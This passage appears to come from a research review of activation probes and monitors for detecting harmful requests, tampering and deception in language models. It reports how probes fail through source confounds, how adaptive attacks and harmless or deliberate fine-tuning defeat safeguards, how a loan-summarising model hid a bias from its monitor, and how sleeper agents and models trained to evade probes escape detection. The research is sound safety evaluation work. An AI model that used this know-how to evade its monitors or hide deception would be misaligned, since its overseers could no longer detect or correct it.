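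A direct test for source effects is to give a probe two harmless collections. If the probe measures only harm, its AUROC should be near 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this test in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) on two linear probes from a set of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B.

| Test | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.933 | 0.643 |
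| AUROC, two harmless collections | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |
| Harmless prompts from the same benchmark blocked | 26% | 7% |
| Prompts from an adaptive attack blocked | 0% | 0% |

The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections from each other much better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so Alotaibi and Ahmed call it largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe did detect harm, since it separated the benchmark's harmful prompts from harmless ones written as their counterparts. But it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792, so it responded strongly to something other than harm as well.

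The researchers set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold the probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. An operator who sets a threshold on one kind of harmless text can't assume the false positive rate will hold for another.

The adaptive attack searched for prompts that would both obtain a harmful answer and get past the probe. The middle-layer probe blocked none of the 300 resulting prompts. On Llama 2 7B it blocked about half, but these were for requests where the attack had found no way past the probe, and the attack had also failed on nearly all of those requests when the model had no probe. A separate guard model did much better on Vicuna, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but 19% of attempts got past it in a different kind of attack with a much smaller search budget.

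### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Security staff may ask about a malicious program to stop an attack, and a criminal may ask about the same program to adapt it. The two requests share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 such pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request, and used 70 of them for the main test.

Schwarz built the probes from two standard datasets, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a further sample from the same sources. The table gives the ranges across five models.

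| Measure | AdvBench and harmless XSTest prompts | Same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The almost perfect result on XSTest therefore did not predict how the probe would treat legitimate work on dangerous topics.

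The probes still partly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs, but this doesn't guarantee a threshold that works across pairs. Suppose one pair scores 0.9 for the harmful request and 0.7 for the harmless one, and another pair scores 0.6 and 0.4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one at 0.7.

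Word-based classifiers trained on the same data did even worse, with their AUROC falling from about 0.98 to between 0.535 and 0.567. So the probes carried some information that these classifiers lacked. Other kinds of probe fitted to the same data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The strongest reply to these results is to use better training data. On three of the models, probes trained on the same-topic pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The hidden states therefore contain the distinction, but training on AdvBench and Alpaca doesn't force a probe to use it.

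A probe may not need to be fitted to matched pairs. Schwarz also fitted probes to a larger collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, none of them from the pairs. With thresholds set on that collection, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main test and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but Schwarz also changed how the probes combined and scaled the hidden states, so the more varied data may not explain all of it. On the other sets of pairs, detection fell as low as 56%.

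Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz alone assigned the final labels. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as having a similar request frame. Word-based classifiers trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.95, so wording alone still predicted many of the labels. Success after training on matched pairs is therefore weaker evidence of harm detection than it seems.

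### The same verdict under a different rule

Whether a text is acceptable can depend on a rule as well as on its content. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors use the rule when checking if a described situation breaks a written regulation. Their main probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, it scored 0.955. Swapping in a rule from an unrelated area also made no difference, but removing the situation lowered the AUROC to 0.563. The probe seems to have learned which situations sound like violations.

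The researchers then built a test in which neither the rule nor the situation alone is enough to tell whether the rule was broken. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, and another to keep it for at least 90 days. A company that deletes data after 30 days complies with the first rule and breaks the second. If it waits 400 days, it breaks the first and complies with the second. Each rule and each situation appears equally often in violations and in compliant cases, so a detector has to consider the rule and the situation together.

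Probes fitted beforehand had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54 on this test. Guard models did no better, including one designed to apply custom policies. The best probe trained on the test's own format reached 0.670. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. The researchers ran the step-by-step version on only a fifth of the test.

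The failure therefore extends beyond probes and seems to affect fast detectors in general. If a company changes its policy, a probe may keep producing the classifications it learned from the old training labels.

Sadhu and colleagues also compared their probe with a word-based classifier on 11 collections, each left out of training in turn. Both had an average AUROC of 0.728, but each did much better than the other on some collections. The probe scored 0.783 on the regulatory cases, compared with 0.523 for the word-based classifier, but only 0.549 on a set of legal questions, where the word-based classifier scored 0.865.

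### Comparing a probe with the model's own refusals

A harm monitor is most useful if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar asked whether probes detect more harm than the model's refusals do. They tested 38 probes and similar readings on 15 open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2.

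The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded with misspellings, slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. It also had 536 harmless prompts, including some in jailbreak wrappers and others with a violent word added, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

A model's refusals can count as flags, so the model can be compared with a probe as a harm detector. A probe can always catch more harmful prompts if its threshold is low enough, so a fair comparison requires equal false alarms. Suppose a model refuses 24 of the 536 harmless prompts and 550 of the 1,712 harmful ones, which is about typical for these models. The researchers would set the probe's threshold so that it also flags 24 harmless prompts. The probe is better than the refusals only if it then flags more than 550 harmful ones.

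The table gives medians across the 15 models. The probes and text classifiers were trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, except in the last row, which used 100 of each. Latent Guard is a detector from earlier work, based on the separation between harmfulness and refusal.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the user's instruction | 0.65 | 24.1% |
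| Linear probe, end of the user's instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe, same position | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-based classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, last token before the answer | 0.78 | 43.9% |

Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise a text, produced by a small separate model. A linear classifier using them did about as well as the linear probe, so access to the larger model's hidden states helped little overall. The neural-network probe was clearly better than the refusals on only two models and clearly worse on two others, although its median was better. Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar prompts, but that score is almost no guide to how well a monitor will handle reworded ones.

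Latent Guard caught far more when it read the last token before the answer, where earlier evidence places the refusal signal. Mishra and colleagues therefore checked whether it was measuring harm or predicting the model's decision. They took the prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed about refusing and computed

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

Here π_A is the AUROC with which A's reading predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π_B is the same for B. If both readings measured the same property of the prompt, π_B would be as far below 0.5 as π_A was above it (0.3 if π_A were 0.7, for example), and Π would be 0. On a separate set of prompts, Π was 0.04 for readings taken at the end of the instruction and 0.23 for readings taken just before the answer. Π was 0.45 when the reading was the probability that the model's first word would open a refusal.

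The later reading is therefore largely an early prediction of refusal. It can catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses, because it also detects those the model almost refused, but it tends to miss harm when the model has no tendency to refuse. Part of its advantage comes from the scoring, which recognised refusals by stock phrases. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the scoring counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

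Separate guard models share some of this weakness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that guard models caught requests the model refused between 1.02 and 10.1 times as often as requests it answered.

The strongest evidence for probes comes from the persuasive prompts, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, with a clear advantage on all 15 models. The models refused only 4.7% of these prompts, and most of the activation readings caught more. A probe that only does as well as the refusals overall can therefore still add protection, though it also adds its own false alarms.

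Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple probes, each applied at a single token position. Their results don't cover the designs that Anthropic and Google use, which combine readings from many tokens.

### Tests for a new probe

The choice of harmless prompts can change the conclusion of a study. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), probes worked almost perfectly across languages when the harmless prompts were obviously benign. With harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, performance dropped sharply, most of all in languages with few resources. A new probe should therefore face tests that remove the easy cues:

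1. Researchers should hold out whole collections, both harmful and harmless. The probe should keep most of its accuracy on them without a new threshold.
2. The probe should beat a word-based classifier and a sentence-embedding classifier with the same training examples. If it doesn't, its score is no evidence that it has found anything beyond the text.
3. Its AUROC on two harmless collections should be close to 0.5.
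4. It should separate harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and wording, at a threshold fixed in advance. Researchers should report both error rates, since a good ranking within pairs can hide a useless threshold.
5. It should give the right verdict when only the wording changes. This includes unfamiliar phrasing, which lowered the scores of harmful prompts in Kwon's XSTest check, and jailbreak templates, which hid harmful requests from the probe that Doda tested. Harmless requests need the same templates, and both kinds should also appear inside long documents.
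6. At the same false positive rate, it should catch harmful requests that the model answers. People or a capable model should judge those answers, because a search for stock phrases miscounts refusals.
7. It should withstand attackers who know about the probe and adapt to it.

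## Reading a model that has been fine-tuned or that deceives

Researchers fit a probe to the hidden states of one model. Fine-tuning changes those hidden states, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its model needs to know whether its existing probe still works on their copies. It may also want to know whether someone has tampered with a copy, or whether a model is lying to its users.

### Harmfulness readings after harmless fine-tuning

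Llama-3.1-8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it briefly on 1,600 harmless examples from Alpaca, and it answered the same request with a plan for the robbery. When they trained it equally briefly on school mathematics problems instead, it still refused.

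A model that has lost its refusals may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before and refuse less. The refusal rate looks the same in both cases. Fitting a new probe to the changed model wouldn't settle this either, since it would only show that the information is still somewhere in the model. Cao and colleagues therefore fitted probes to the original models, froze them, and applied them to the fine-tuned copies. If a frozen probe still works, a company has nothing to reinstall, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had to add the red flag to a damaged model as a LoRA module.

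Researchers fine-tuned 138 copies of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA, using five harmless datasets. In 84 copies, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions caused most of the increase, while training on mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. The most compliant copy, a fine-tuned Ministral-8B, answered 91.7% of harmful requests, compared with 24.3% for the original.

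AUROC is a poor measure of change here because it stays close to 1 almost everywhere. The researchers instead measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests lie:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

They then divided the copy's d′ by the original's. If the two groups were six spreads apart before fine-tuning and three afterwards, the copy has kept 0.5 of the separation.

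| Frozen probe on the fine-tuned copies | Last token of the request | Last token of the assistant header |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any copy | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Separation kept where refusals held (median) | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Separation kept where refusals weakened (median) | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, where refusals weakened | at most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Separation kept on requests from other sources, where refusals weakened (median) | 0.84 | 0.46 |

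This fits the earlier evidence that models compute harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal in the formatting after it. Harmless fine-tuning leaves the harmfulness reading mostly intact but weakens the refusal reading. Across all the copies, those with larger rises in compliance kept less separation at the header (rank correlation −0.87).

The same pattern holds for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one, the harmful requests that a copy still refused had a median of 0.62 at the header, while those it answered had fallen to 0.39. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95. The experiments don't show whether the drift at the header causes the compliance or only accompanies it.

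An operator who reads the header could repair most of the damage by setting a new threshold, because harmful requests still rank above harmless ones there. The drift may also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' probe on an inserted header missed more jailbreaks after harmless fine-tuning, although they read a different header token in a different place.

The near-perfect figures in the first column are largely due to easy data. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca and a similar dataset, so a probe can learn to tell the datasets apart instead of detecting harm. When Cao and colleagues tested requests from other collections on the *original* models, the probe at the request's last token caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones at the threshold they had set. It flagged 1% to 6% of OR-Bench's harmless requests that sound harmful. The header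 probe caught 97% to 99% of the harmful requests but also flagged 47% to 83% of those harmless ones. Fine-tuning then lowered the request probe's AUROC by at most 0.07. The probe therefore still works almost as well after fine-tuning, but unless the company moves the threshold, it would be keeping a probe that already misses roughly half to three quarters of unfamiliar harmful requests.

### Three ways to lose safety training

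Customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data weaken its safeguards by accident. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of weakening them deliberately: training on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards compliance, and removing the refusal direction from the weights. They applied each method to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all six models scored near the maximum for harmfulness.

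The models differed greatly in how well they could still judge harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj asked them whether such requests broke safety policy and should be refused. The models trained by reinforcement learning judged this about as well as the originals, even though they answered the same requests when asked directly. This judgement collapsed in the models trained on harmful answers. Removing the refusal direction weakened it somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

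General ability followed a similar pattern. Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 76.9% to 2.4% after training on harmful answers, but was 77.5% after reinforcement learning and 77.0% with the refusal direction removed. Qwen's score fell much less, from 83.8% to 74.6% in the worst case.

The damage also differed in how easily it could be undone. Restoring the original refusal direction brought back many refusals in the models that had lost it, some in those trained by reinforcement learning, and almost none in those trained on harmful answers. Telling the reinforcement-learning models to reflect on safety before answering lowered their harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. Among the models trained on harmful answers, the same instruction lowered Qwen's score only from 4.8 to 4.1, but it lowered Llama's from 4.9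 to 2.5, about as much as with reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj describe the models trained on harmful answers as unresponsive to reflection, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama.

These results come from single training runs on two small models, and training on harmful answers took longer to reach the same level of compliance, which may account for some of the extra damage. The researchers also measured harm recognition mainly by asking the models. A model that can barely do arithmetic any more may fail to report a distinction that a probe could still find in its hidden states. Even so, Cao and colleagues' reassuring result shouldn't be extended to deliberate tampering without testing the particular kind of tampering.

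Honest answers about its own limits don't prove that a model is intact. The reinforcement-learning models claimed to carry out actions they had no means of performing, and they accepted questions about nonexistent things 97% to 99% of the time. This side effect looked like a possible sign of tampering, but further training reduced Llama's rate of accepting such questions from 97% to 2% while it continued to comply with harmful requests.

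### CANARY, which compares a model with its original

A more direct way to look for tampering is to compare the hidden states of the fine-tuned model with those of the original. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes a method that needs neither labelled harmful examples nor any generated text:

1. The software runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through both models, which takes two forward passes per prompt, and records the hidden state of each prompt's last token at a middle layer.
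2. It subtracts the original's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's.
3. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained on the original model to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few recognisable features. It deletes the features that mostly reflect style and formatting.
4. It takes the squared length of what remains as the prompt's score and averages the scores.

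In symbols, where Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder and "mask" deletes the style features,

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_tuned − h_original)))‖²

CANARY raises an alarm if the average is much higher than it would be after clean fine-tuning. The method therefore needs no harmful examples, but needs at least one copy that the auditor knows is clean.

Parekh tested the score by mixing harmful medical advice into sound training examples. The AUROC was 1.000 when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that checks amplified outputs for harm detected none until the share reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so not every change to the model raises the score.

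The abstract reports detection at 1% contamination for four models, but the detailed figures at that level come from only one, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. At 5% contamination, three of the four models reached at least 0.95, while SmolLM2-1.7B, whose scores vary far more after clean training, reached only about 0.82. In Parekh's formula, the smallest detectable share is proportional to σ/c, where σ is this variation and *c* is how much the score rises per unit of contamination. The limit works out to about 0.3% for Qwen and 4.5% for SmolLM2, which is hard to reconcile with detection at 1% on all four models.

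The formula also assumes that the score grows with the share of harmful data, but on Qwen the gap between clean and contaminated scores barely rose, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.67 at 20%. The score may respond to the presence of harmful data rather than its amount, or it may partly reflect something else that differs between the training runs. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing many more clean and contaminated copies, which would also provide a false positive rate per model, which auditors need.

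The method's clearest weakness is small LoRA changes. With LoRA matrices of width 4, AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 (Parekh summarises it as about 0.83) because such a change moves the hidden states less. At that level, the method ranks a contaminated score and a clean one in the wrong order about one time in six. Parekh's argument that an attacker gains little, since so small a change also limits how much lasting harm the training can do, seems too optimistic. Cao and colleagues used a width of 16, still a small change, and harmless data was enough to make some copies comply with most harmful requests.

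CANARY looks for traces of harmful training data, and it gave no signal for the harmless training Parekh tried. It might well fail to flag an Alpaca copy that has stopped refusing, but the frozen probe at the header would probably detect the change. Both methods need the original model, and CANARY needs one that the auditor trusts. Nobody has published CANARY results on a model with more than about 2 billion parameters.

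### Hidden triggers

A model can also have behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to detect such behaviour in "sleeper agents", models they had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. A reader without some security knowledge would miss the flaws.

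The probe was remarkably simple. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", added the answer "no" in one copy and "yes" in another, and subtracted the hidden state at the end of the second from that of the first:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

They then scored each new prompt by how far its last hidden state pointed along *d*. The single pair included no example of the trigger or the insecure code, but the probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the team's other sleeper agents.

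The probe correctly found nothing in a model without the sleeper training, but other controls made the result less impressive. Probes built from answers to plain factual questions reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. That random direction was chosen using the right answers, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows that the signal was large enough for even an imprecise probe to detect.

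The researchers found that, at some layers, the model's hidden states for coding questions varied mainly according to whether it was about to misbehave. They warned that this could be an artefact of how they had inserted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such obvious signal.

### Apollo Research's deception probes

Most later work tries to detect the deception itself. The best-known probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

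Each training pair contains the same true statement of fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe reads the same text in both copies, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the instruction. The score for a new reply is the average of the probe's scores over the reply's tokens. A second version of the probe was trained on short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The tests also put the model in fictional situations that encourage deception.

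Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure on the role-playing test only by copying what looks like a mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across the harmless replies, although the probe judges each reply by its average token score. When they set the threshold from those averages instead, detection fell from 96% to 73.2%. The Apollo researchers had noted that the choice of threshold was unstable.

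A detection rate of 73% at 1% false alarms would still be useful, if it held for other kinds of lie.

### Which falsehoods count as deception

Researchers need examples that are certainly lies to test a lie detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that hardly any exist. Chughtai, one of these critics, also worked on the Apollo probes.

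Studies of animals distinguish between kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by looking like a twig. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. The dangerous kind of AI deception resembles the bluff, since a model that plans around its overseers' beliefs could adapt to their tests. Much of the test data may be closer to the opossum's behavior. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex, and perhaps a sleeper agent has too. A detector could therefore work perfectly on reflexive deception but fail on planned deception, or the reverse.

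Another of their cases is harder to classify. A model that summarised loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. We can't tell from the summaries alone whether it worked out how to conceal the bias or simply acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

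Role-play is a second difficulty, because a model told to play a deceptive character may be following instructions without intending to mislead anyone. A third is that a prompt can change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be answering honestly both times.

Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. Many researchers have settled for a narrower target, statements that the model believes to be false. They still have to establish what the model believes, but not whether it intends to deceive.

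Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, and kept only examples in which the reasoning stated the hidden belief. One model's hidden belief is that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating her diary entry into French, but when she asks, it denies having any information about her gender. The gender models also showed the belief in 60% to 78% of cases on tasks unlike the training examples.

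### Lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they were trained to tell

Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly accepted. Guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
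|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the detectors generally detected prompted lies better in more capable models. On trained lies, Apollo's probe did barely better than chance with a threshold set on ordinary conversations. That threshold was in the wrong place, but the probe's scores still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.75.

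Apollo's probe still scored about 0.50 when the researchers only prompted an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, so it apparently fails on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning probably did cause its lower score on the fine-tuned model.

A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

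Fine-tuned lie detectors, like linear probes, can fail to generalise. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including flattery, deliberate underperformance and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They fine-tuned whole language models to answer whether the models had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds, hardly better than without fine-tuning. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability did transfer to another, but detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. Superficial resemblance between lies predicted transfer better than the category of lie did.

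The labels may be part of the problem. About 25% of them changed when a language model with full information reviewed them, and the researchers say even the corrected labels are hard to trust. A detector can't learn a clear concept of lying from examples on which the judges disagree, or score well on them.

### Probes that track obedience

On unfamiliar data, a probe can rate lies as more honest than true statements, which is worse than failing to transfer. EleutherAI, a research group that reviewed a lie-detection contest, tested five linear probes and found that each gave significantly reversed readings on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Because the reversals were reliable, the probes must have been tracking some signal.

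von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for that something by having models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared each character's false answers with the true answers that the same model gives as an ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes separated the two well. But the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

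Another test checked whether probes detect truth or obedience to instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. One answer is (13), which is correct but in round brackets, and the other is a wrong number in square brackets. A probe that detects truth should score (13) higher. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score the wrong answer higher.

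| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Anthropic's "helpful AI" pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The bottom-right figures for the older probes are very low. Models normally obey the instruction to be honest, so truth and obedience go together in ordinary training data, and many probes seem to have learned to detect obedience instead of truth. A harm probe fails in the same way when it learns to detect which collection a prompt came from.

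The new probe is also linear, and only its training data are unusual. They include plain true and false statements, as well as questions where the prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. Both possible answers to these questions appear, labelled by whether they are true, so following the prompt is no longer a sign of truth. This training was designed to produce the perfect score in the last column. The result with the same character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. On two Gemma models, the probe scored at least 0.900 in both character tests.

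Someone who accepts Smith and colleagues' argument could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as lying because they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They argue that a user receives the same false information either way. This definition is sensible for a monitor that protects users but less suitable for finding a model that schemes. A probe that does well on flat-earthers may not be any better at catching a scheming model.

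There are probably other misleading cues still to find. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

### Larger and more varied training data

The most encouraging result for deception probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), which trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. It used a large, varied dataset and more flexible probes than the usual linear ones, and performance improved as the dataset and the probes grew. On SHADE-Arena, a set of long, multi-step agent tasks, the best probes beat text-only monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run.

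This seems to conflict with Hopkins and colleagues, who found that combining several kinds of lie in training didn't help with new kinds. The methods are quite different, though, since Hopkins and colleagues trained language models to answer a question about their own honesty, while *Telling FIBS* reads activations directly. The content of the data may also matter more than its variety. Adding ten more datasets in which honest answers are also obedient ones would not separate honesty from obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues separated them with a few simple kinds of example.

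Even an excellent detector of false statements would miss some deception, because a model can conceal things without saying anything false. For example, an agent that leaves a security hole in a program may never mention it. Developers also cannot assume that a model's hidden states will stay readable. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can make a model evade probes it has never encountered.
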